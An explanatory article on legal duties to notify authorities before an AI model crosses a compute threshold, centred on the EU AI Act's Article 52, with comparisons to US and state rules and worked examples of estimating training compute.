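# Duties to notify authorities before an AI model reaches a regulatory threshold

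## What an anticipatory notification duty is

An anticipatory notification duty is a legal duty to tell an authority that one expects to meet a threshold. In AI law, a threshold is a measurable level, such as an amount of computing or a capability, at which legal duties begin. The clearest example is Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires a company training a very large AI model to notify the European Commission once it knows that the model will pass a set amount of computing, even if training still has months to run. Several American laws and orders also bring information about advanced models to a government, but most provide instead for reports on planned work, regular summaries of risk, or accounts of past incidents.

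These duties are recent. Governments used to learn of a leading new model when its developer announced it, unless the developer chose to tell them earlier (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). American and European rules began to change this in 2023 and 2024.

### Training, and how to count it

The AI models these laws cover consist of many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts its growth at about fourfold a year since 2010. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many.

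Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of hardware. An NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to run about 5,300 of these chips at full speed for ten weeks. Real runs need more, because chips rarely work at their peak. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the Trump administration later rescinded, used both measures, setting a threshold for models in total operations and a separate one for computing clusters in operations per second.

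Pre-training is the first large training run, in which the developer trains the model on a very large amount of general text, images or other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet ready for use in a product.

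Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour after pre-training. Developers may train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that this stage usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they advised regulators to leave it out of the compute count. EU and California lawmakers counted it anyway. Their choice looks better now, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when people use the model. Counting it also means that a developer can finish pre-training below a threshold and pass it months later, which makes it harder to predict when the model will cross.

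### Why regulators use compute

Duties tied directly to what a model can do would be closer to what regulators worry about, but developers often learn a model's abilities only after training it, Belfield points out, and sometimes only after releasing it, when the harm may already have begun. They can estimate compute before training starts, from the model's design and the quantity of data, and they have good reason to estimate it carefully because so much money is at stake. The EU's lawmakers relied on the same fact. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of a paragraph from the AI Act's preamble, developers allocate computing resources up front, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

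Compute is also a convenient measure for a threshold because a cloud company can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold excludes small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

Compute is a poor measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each link is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted compute to serve only as a first filter, with the required safeguards depending on tests of the model itself. They also argued that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that impose little burden and can be reversed. Notification fits that description well,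 since it takes little work and commits nobody to a view of the model's risk.

Training compute is a weaker guide to a model's risk than it was in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways to gain capability with little or no extra training compute. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and may stay under the threshold. Another is to let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to the compute a model uses when answering, though it still recommends training compute as a preliminary screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary". That seems fair for notification in particular, because developers can supply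 a compute figure earlier than any test result.

### Four moments for notice

A law can demand notice at four moments:

- When the developer plans the work. Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about any ongoing or planned activity to develop a model above 10^26 operations.
- When the developer comes to expect a crossing. The European Commission's *Article 52* page prints the EU rule, which gives a provider (a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) two weeks from when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the condition.
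- When the model crosses the threshold. Article 52 applies here as well, with two weeks from the crossing itself.
- After an incident. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations, 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank. Illinois has enacted incident reporting too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

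The federal government currently imposes no duty at any of these moments. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the framework lets a developer ask officials whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and lets it give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

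Only the first two moments are anticipatory. A developer files California's incident reports after an event, so they can warn only of what may follow, although commentators often group them with anticipatory duties. In its findings, the California Legislature described incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment. SB 53 does look ahead when it defines a frontier developer, because it counts the computing power that a company "intends to use" as well as what it has used. But that definition only determines who the law covers, and does not require anyone to tell the state that they expect to cross the threshold.

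### The five parts of a duty

Any notification duty has five parts: who must notify, what triggers the notice, how long they have to give it, what it contains, and what the authority may then do. The laws and proposals that follow can all be compared on these parts, and changing one part can completely alter a duty's effect.

An outsider can in principle check whether a model has reached a given count of operations. But if the duty is triggered when the developer knows that a model will reach that count, an authority that wants to punish a late notice has to show what the company knew and when. The trigger also affects how much time the authority has to prepare. A deadline of two weeks from the first realistic forecast may leave it months, while two weeks from the crossing may leave it no time at all.

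Contents vary just as widely. EU guidelines call for an estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A much longer list comes from Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, a paper on the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Besides expected compute, Belfield suggests that companies disclose:

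- the dates on which training will begin and end;
- the kinds of data, for example whether they include biological sequences;
- the capability the company expects, and whether it comes near any risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- where the computing clusters are and who owns them;
- security measures;
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

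The authority's powers matter most. Under the weakest duties it only files the notice, under stronger ones the developer must wait for a period after giving notice before going ahead, and under the strongest the authority can refuse permission. Belfield expects governments to require first notice of planned training runs, later a risk assessment, and eventually prior approval of the kind regulators already give for rocket launches. In the United States, the June 2026 order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out. But three months later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have such a blocking power.

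### The case for early notice

The most practical argument for advance notice is that it gives governments and others time to prepare. Belfield says this would help government testing institutes, which need staff free when training ends, as well as cyber-defence agencies, police, schools and retraining services. Belfield thinks governments that get no warning can only react, and may overreact.

Something like this happened in Washington in 2026. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation from the start. In April, Anthropic gave a restricted release to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then began to consider government review of models before release. A compute notice may not have helped, because officials would have learned from it that a large model was coming, but not that it would be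 unusually good at hacking.

Early notice also helps with testing, and a detailed notice helps much more than a bare one. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between compute, data and performance, known as scaling laws. A company's figures for training time, compute, data and expected capability should therefore roughly agree, and Belfield proposes that authorities compare them and ask about any that don't fit. After training, officials can compare what the company did with what it promised, including how much time it gave outside testers.

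Finally, some interventions are possible only early. The preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, raises this concern about open-source models. Once a developer has released such a model, compliance measures become harder to carry out because others already hold copies, so notice after release is worth very little. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits companies' voluntary promises to notify governments with giving regulators time to prepare for incidents. That may be generous, since the Google DeepMind promise it cites applies when a model *reaches* a critical capability level, and by then the time for preparing has mostly gone.

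### The case against

The obvious objection is the burden on companies. Belfield answers that they already have all the information they would report, because nobody starts a training run of this size without a plan. That seems right for the paperwork alone. Delay is a more serious burden, and it comes from requirements that a law adds beyond notification. An earlier draft of the June 2026 order reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House pulled that draft and signed a version with 30 days, after the president reportedly worried that the draft would hold back American companies against Chinese ones.

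The objection about false alarms is harder to answer, because forecasting always produces some. A developer may cancel a training run or stop it early, after the authority has already prepared for the model. Probably more often, the developer finishes the model, but it poses little danger for its size. Heim and Koessler accept that a low threshold will cover too many models and a high one too few, and that nobody knows the right level. Article 52 partly allows for this by letting a provider argue, along with its notice, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

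Companies also worry about revealing secrets. A rival could use the date training ends to guess the release date, or the amount of compute to guess costs and performance, and then change its own plans to release first. Belfield takes this worry seriously and adds that a description of a company's defences would help an attacker. He proposes publishing little and giving the rest to the company's home government in confidence. This protects against competitors reasonably well, but less well against spies, for whom a government file of every large training run would be an attractive target.

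Last, an authority may receive notices and do nothing with them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Threshold notices should be easier to handle than incident reports, at least at first. In 2024 Belfield thought that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a small expert office could have read everything they sent. The number of notices will rise if the thresholds stay the same, because computing is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the chip bill for a run of 10^26 operations would fall from $70 million to $7 million in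 about seven years. Raising the threshold would limit the number of notices, but better algorithms also let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so a higher threshold could miss models that warrant review.

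## The European Union's duty to notify before a model crosses the threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act defines the Act's most heavily regulated class of models, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 52 sets out how models enter and can leave that class, and its first sentence contains the duty to notify. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Three weeks after that, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

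The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package but did not change Article 52. The European Commission's online edition, current to 27 July 2026, labels each passage that the Omnibus added or changed, and Article 52 has no label. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also published answers to common questions, including how compute thresholds relate to systemic risk. The AI Office can use such answers to explain the two-week limit, but not to change it.

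### High-impact capabilities and the compute presumption

Article 52 applies only to general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act gives no firm test for this, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft used a lower figure and called it a legal presumption, while the final version calls its figure only an indication. A model that does one narrow job falls outside the rules however large it is. The Commission's examples include models for transcribing speech, playing chess and predicting weather patterns, so the developer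 of a very large weather model would not have to give notice.

A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but the provider can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

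The difference between the condition and the presumption matters most for capable models that took little compute to train. For example, a company might use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a leading one, and expect it to match the leading model's capabilities. Article 52(1) ties the duty to the condition, so on its wording the company should notify. But the European Commission's guidelines recognise only two triggers until it adopts further rules. These are the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. The guidelines also don't count the compute used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total.

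Recital 112 supports the Commission's view because it refers to the requirements "that lead to the presumption". The narrow view is also far easier to apply, but it means the Commission must find capable low-compute models itself.

### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires notice "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. A company that has its figures ready therefore shouldn't routinely take the full two weeks.

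Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, points out that developers allocate their compute up front. It also says early notice is meant to help the AI Office anticipate a model's arrival on the market and to let the company start working with the office early.

The European Commission's guidelines explain how providers should meet this duty. Providers plan a large pre-training run in advance, so they should estimate the model's total training compute before the run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider should keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

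Two hypothetical cases show when the two-week notice period starts. One company plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP for March and finishes its compute estimate on 20 January, so its notice is due by 3 February. Another starts a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP without giving notice, then decides in June on extra post-training that will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Its two weeks run from the June decision, even if the model won't cross the threshold until August.

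Neither the Act nor the guidelines require notice before training starts. A company that finished its estimate the day before training could notify almost two weeks into the run, unless the Commission could show that the company knew earlier or had delayed. Large runs also pass the threshold early in training. At a steady pace, a twelve-week run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP passes it after three weeks, so the AI Office might learn of the model only days beforehand. In most cases the office should still have months before release, because the company has to finish pre-training, then do post-training and testing.

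The guidelines also define what counts as one model. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, not with earlier small experiments. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle, so a company can't restart the count by training a model further and renaming it. If later training takes a released model over the threshold, the provider must give notice then.

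When the duty first applied, the Commission expected companies to notify it by 16 August 2025 if they had already trained a large model for later release in the EU, or were training or planning one. Companies with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. Article 52(1) calls for information showing that the requirement "has been met", which is awkward wording for a model that hasn't met it yet. The European Commission's guidelines mention only the compute estimate, which the provider should give to two significant figures, and the method behind it, including any approximations. They don't mention training dates, a planned release date or the abilities the provider expects, most of which Belfield's list would include. The AI Office has to learn these from later contact with the provider. The guidelines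 sensibly encourage informal cooperation during training, but it is voluntary.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission regards a company that further trains an existing model as the provider of a new model only if the change is large. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

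A modifier who meets this test with a systemic-risk model must notify under Article 52, because the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The duty can apply even when the modifier's own compute is well below 10^25 FLOP. The trigger is 4 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model took 1.2 × 10^25, and 2 × 10^25 if it took 6 × 10^25, so modifiers of the largest models can use the most compute before they must notify.

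The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have needlessly discouraged work on large models. In 2025 it accepted that few modifications would meet the test and described it as mainly forward-looking. The test doesn't apply to the original provider or anyone working on its behalf. Any further training they do adds to the original model's compute total.

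### What happens after notice

A company doesn't have to pause training when it notifies the Commission. Article 52 requires neither a waiting period nor approval, so the company can start a run the same day it sends its notice. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission to reply, so the Commission's silence has no legal meaning.

The Act requires only the notice until the model meets the condition, which for a large run will usually happen in the middle of training. From then on, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and other cyberattacks, and report serious incidents.

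The closest thing to a requirement to pause development is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. But the company makes this judgement itself, and notifying the Commission doesn't trigger it.

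Under the Code, notifying does set a deadline for the safety framework, the document in which a signatory explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The signatory must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying, then give the AI Office access to it within five business days. A company that notifies before pre-training must therefore finish its framework while the model is still at an early stage. This most affects newcomers, because an established developer will already have a framework and only needs to keep it up to date. The timing of the longer report on the model itself depends on when the model is released, not on when the company notifies.

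### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider that argues for an exception along with its notice bears the burden of proof. The European Commission says it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which is a demanding test.

The simplest argument against classification is that the model won't be among the most advanced. The provider should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training methods. A provider that contests the classification therefore tells the AI Office much more than one that accepts it.

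This argument should become easier to make for models just above the threshold. The Commission regards "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time and will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Training GPT-4 already took about twice that amount, so a model that barely crosses the threshold today may be well behind the most advanced models.

Early notice has a drawback for companies because, under the guidelines, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A company that notifies before training has to show that its future model won't match today's best, while one that waits until the model is finished can compare it with stronger rivals. This gives companies a reason to delay, which works against the purpose of the rule, though the incentive is probably small next to the risk of a fine.

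The other possible argument is that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) defends a reading of Article 51 that requires both high-impact capabilities and actual systemic risk, which a model with near-perfect guardrails might not present. The Commission rejects the guardrails example because it considers that safeguards, whether in place or planned, reduce a risk that still exists and that the provider must keep managing.

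The Commission has the better argument about notification before training, when a provider can only promise safeguards. The objection has more force once a model is finished, because Article 52(2) allows an exception for models that pose no systemic risk, and providers have few ways to show that their model qualifies if the Commission won't consider safeguards.

If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's obligations in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

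### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also act without a notice, both when a provider failed to notify and when nobody had recognised that a model met the requirements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* shows. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and the office does its own monitoring.

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the designation applies retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, so the failure doesn't legally postpone the additional duties. The provider also risks a fine. If the Commission instead designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

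| What happens | When the additional duties begin or end |
|---|---|
| The provider notifies and doesn't argue | They begin when the model meets the condition |
| The provider argues and the Commission rejects its case | They begin when the model meets the condition |
| The provider argues and the Commission accepts its case | They end when the provider learns of the decision |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | They begin, retroactively, when the model met the condition |
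| The Commission designates a model as equivalent to the most advanced | They begin when the provider learns of the decision |

Six months after an equivalence designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must give new reasons, and after a refusal the provider must wait another six months. Article 52(5) gives this right only to providers in the last row of the table. A provider doesn't have it if the Commission rejected the argument sent with its notice, even if its model has since fallen far behind the best models. This looks like an oversight, and it makes the comparison with the best models at the time of the notice more important.

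The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. That protection matters for early notices, because naming models still in training would reveal companies' plans.

### Whose knowledge counts, and how certain it must be

The notification period in Article 52 starts when "it becomes known" that the requirement will be met, but the article doesn't specify who has to know. Inside a large company, the engineers who reserve the chips may know months before the lawyers do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a notification may be due if the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to meet the requirement. This standard is objective, so a company couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had told its legal department.

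The duty to notify works less well when another company holds the information about training compute. If one firm commissions a model from another and releases it under its own name, the Commission's guidelines treat the first firm as the provider, although only the second may know how much compute was used. A company also becomes the provider of a model it didn't train if it builds the model into a product for sale in the EU after the developer has clearly excluded the model from that market. The Commission offers an alternative test to companies that modify a model without knowing its original training compute, but none to these firms, which would have to get the figure by contract.

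It is also unsettled how certain a company must be before it has to notify. The Act's phrase, "known that it will be met", sets a stricter condition than the guidelines' "reasonably likely". For example, a company might have a firm plan to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a 60% chance of approving extra post-training that would take the model over the threshold. The company doesn't know that the model will cross the threshold, so under the Act's wording it could wait. But crossing is reasonably likely, so under the guidelines it should probably notify.

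The Commission's guidelines are also inconsistent about when a provider must notify. They set a "reasonably likely" standard, but then describe a procedure based on a single estimate, in which the provider notifies if the estimate reaches the threshold and keeps monitoring if it doesn't. They also accept estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A model honestly estimated at 9 × 10^24 could therefore end up at 1.17 × 10^25, and the guidelines don't say whether a provider should notify when only the upper end of its range reaches the threshold.

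Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what "known" means, since the guidelines are not legally binding, though in practice they bind the Commission, which will enforce them. The uncertainty matters mainly for companies near the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, because the biggest developers plan to exceed it by a wide margin. A cautious company near the threshold would notify, because an unnecessary notice is a small burden compared with a fine.

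### Models not on the EU market

The Act's articles on scope suggest that the duty doesn't bind a company that has trained a model but hasn't released it in the EU. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, and Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97 adds that the obligations apply "once" the model is on the market. Read literally, these provisions mean that a company still training a model isn't yet a provider and that its model isn't yet a general-purpose model.

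Article 52, however, suggests that notice can be due before release. Otherwise, the words "it will be met" would cover only the rare model that crosses the threshold through further training after its release. Recital 112 also refers to models not yet on the market, particularly those that companies plan to release as open source, which would make no sense if notice were due only after release.

The Commission follows this second reading. Its FAQ refers to models "to be placed on the EU market", and its guidelines required early notices in August 2025 from companies that were training models they intended to release, or only planning to train them.

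Recitals support both readings. As Pistillo explains, EU case law allows a recital to help interpret a legal rule but not to override it. The outcome therefore depends on the articles, which favor the second reading. Article 52 deals specifically with timing, while Article 2(8) is a general exemption, and a court would be reluctant to leave the phrase about future crossings with almost no effect. It could reconcile the two articles by holding that a duty to send a short notice doesn't regulate the research itself. Still, the Commission's reading doesn't bind the courts, and a company resisting a fine would have respectable arguments.

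Even on that reading, the duty to notify early depends on whether the developer plans to release the model in the EU. Many developers will have planned a launch in the United States without deciding about Europe. If such a company later chooses to enter the EU, it presumably has to notify at once, but neither the Act nor the guidelines set a deadline. The AI Office might then first hear of a model when it is finished and shortly before its release. The rule gives the least warning about companies that haven't decided whether to enter the EU, and a company's claim to be undecided is hard to disprove.

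### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Pistillo reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and cites a 2026 estimate that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Some models may never be released, including those a developer uses to build their successors. Pistillo examines at length whether the AI Act covers internal use and calls the question open.

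The case for coverage rests on the definition of placing on the market, which includes supply "for use" in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Pistillo points to an EU deforestation law in which the same expression includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, giving staff in the EU access to a model would count as placing it on the market. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and almost erases the difference between placing a model on the market and putting a system into service.

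Pistillo prefers a different argument, based on recital 97. Under that recital, a provider's model should count as being on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union". Models are seldom useful by themselves, so a company that wants its staff to use one will normally build it into a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's software. The model would fall under the Act as soon as employees in an EU office started using the agent.

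Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal AI systems but exempted those containing general-purpose models, it would regulate weaker systems while leaving out the most powerful ones.

There is also considerable textual evidence against coverage. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places an AI *system* on the market or puts it into service, but for *models* it mentions only placing on the market, though lawmakers could easily have added the other phrase. Under a sentence in Recital 97 that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, the obligations should not apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. This sentence seems to address the case directly, and it weakens the argument based on system integration, because almost any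 internal process that uses a model will involve some system.

The European Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. This would cover a developer that uses an unreleased model to run its customer service, but not one that tries out a model on internal memos.

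AI research lies between these cases. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model may well be essential to a product, though a company could answer that the product is a different model which doesn't exist yet. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", but the exemption is unlikely to decide the matter. Pistillo reads it narrowly, partly because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research happens on a small scale, in controlled conditions, and without a product in view. A model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would pass this test, but a general-purpose model that helps build its commercial successor wouldn't.

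Geography also limits the duty. A California company whose staff use a model only in California doesn't supply it for its own use in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) does cover companies outside the EU when they use an AI system's output there, and Pistillo suggests this could include research results sent to European colleagues. But that provision covers systems, not models, so it would be a weak basis for a duty to notify about a model's training compute.

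If the Commission is right about planned releases, much of this dispute no longer matters for notification, though it still matters for the Act's other duties. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU would have to notify the Commission around the start of pre-training, before anyone can use the model internally. The gap is widest for a model that a developer outside the EU intends to keep for its own staff. Even if the model far exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have a good argument that it never had to notify the Commission.

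## How a developer can forecast its training compute

A developer can forecast its training compute from the model's design or from the hardware it plans to use. The European Commission sets out both methods in an annex to its guidelines and accepts any other that is accurate enough. The arithmetic is easy, and forecasts go wrong mainly because plans change or because the developer can't tell in advance how much compute it will need for the work that counts toward the threshold.

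### Estimating from the model

Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter and the backward pass at about four. Together they give the standard formula:

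training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimated training compute for a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. This usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the developer should count only the active ones.

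### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in training. Chips lose time moving data through memory and waiting for one another's results, and Erben and colleagues report that language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%. Peak speed depends on the chip and on how precisely it stores numbers. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit format and roughly twice as many in an 8-bit one. The European Commission counts operations equally in every format, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic may finish sooner, but the switch does not reduce its total.

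Suppose the developer trains the 200-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, or 5.7 × 10^23 a day. Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP after about 17.7 days, and pre-training finishes after about 31.8 days.

If the developer has fixed the model's size and the amount of data, utilisation affects only the dates. At 20% utilisation, the model would cross the threshold on about day 35 and finish training on about day 64, with the same total compute. If the developer has instead rented the chips for 31.8 days and will train for the whole period, the total depends on utilisation. It would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 60% and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, at 20%.

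Hardware failures have little effect on utilisation. Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, but they cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by about 1%.

### What early notice gains

The table compares this run with a much larger one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of the same chips, also at 40% utilisation. Days are counted from the start of pre-training.

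| | Run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per day | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Model crosses 10^25 | Day 17.7 | Day 2.9 |
| Two weeks after crossing | Day 31.7 | Day 16.9 |
| Pre-training ends | Day 31.8 | Day 144.7 |
| Pre-training left at that notice | About 3 hours | About 128 days |

If the EU's two-week notice period started only when a model crossed the threshold, the AI Office could learn of the smaller model as late as about three hours before pre-training ended. If the period starts when the developer settles its training plan, and the developer does that three weeks before training, the notice is due a week before training begins, which gives the office more than five extra weeks.

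For the larger run, more than four months of pre-training would remain even if the developer notified authorities only after crossing the threshold. Advance notice therefore makes the largest proportional difference for models not far above the threshold, which are also the ones whose crossing is hardest to predict.

### When a developer knows enough

A developer learns its compute figure in stages. Erben and colleagues describe the usual sequence, though they relied on limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

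| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough model size and the most compute it could use |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, approximate size and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | How smaller test models behaved, and so a better estimate |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final settings and reserved chips |
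| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | The actual total |

They recommend that a developer give notice when it commits resources, at which point it is confident of its estimate but hasn't yet used most of the compute. Their summary is less consistent about timing, since it puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training.

A single stage for all developers seems too simple. A developer has to know whether its model will cross the threshold, and how early it can know depends on how far its planned compute is from the threshold. A company planning to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP could overestimate by a factor of 40 and still cross 10^25, so it may know months ahead that it will cross, provided it has decided to use the compute on one model. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP may still be unsure after its scaling experiments.

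The sequence also assumes a distinct training run, but a developer that keeps updating one model indefinitely never makes a single large commitment. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a training programme that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period, which a regulator would still have to choose.

### What goes into the EU total

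Under the preamble to the AI Act, training compute includes compute used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Its annex gives examples of compute that providers should and should not count.

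| Computing used for | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Direct updates to the model's parameters, in pre-training or later | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters become part of this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
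| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

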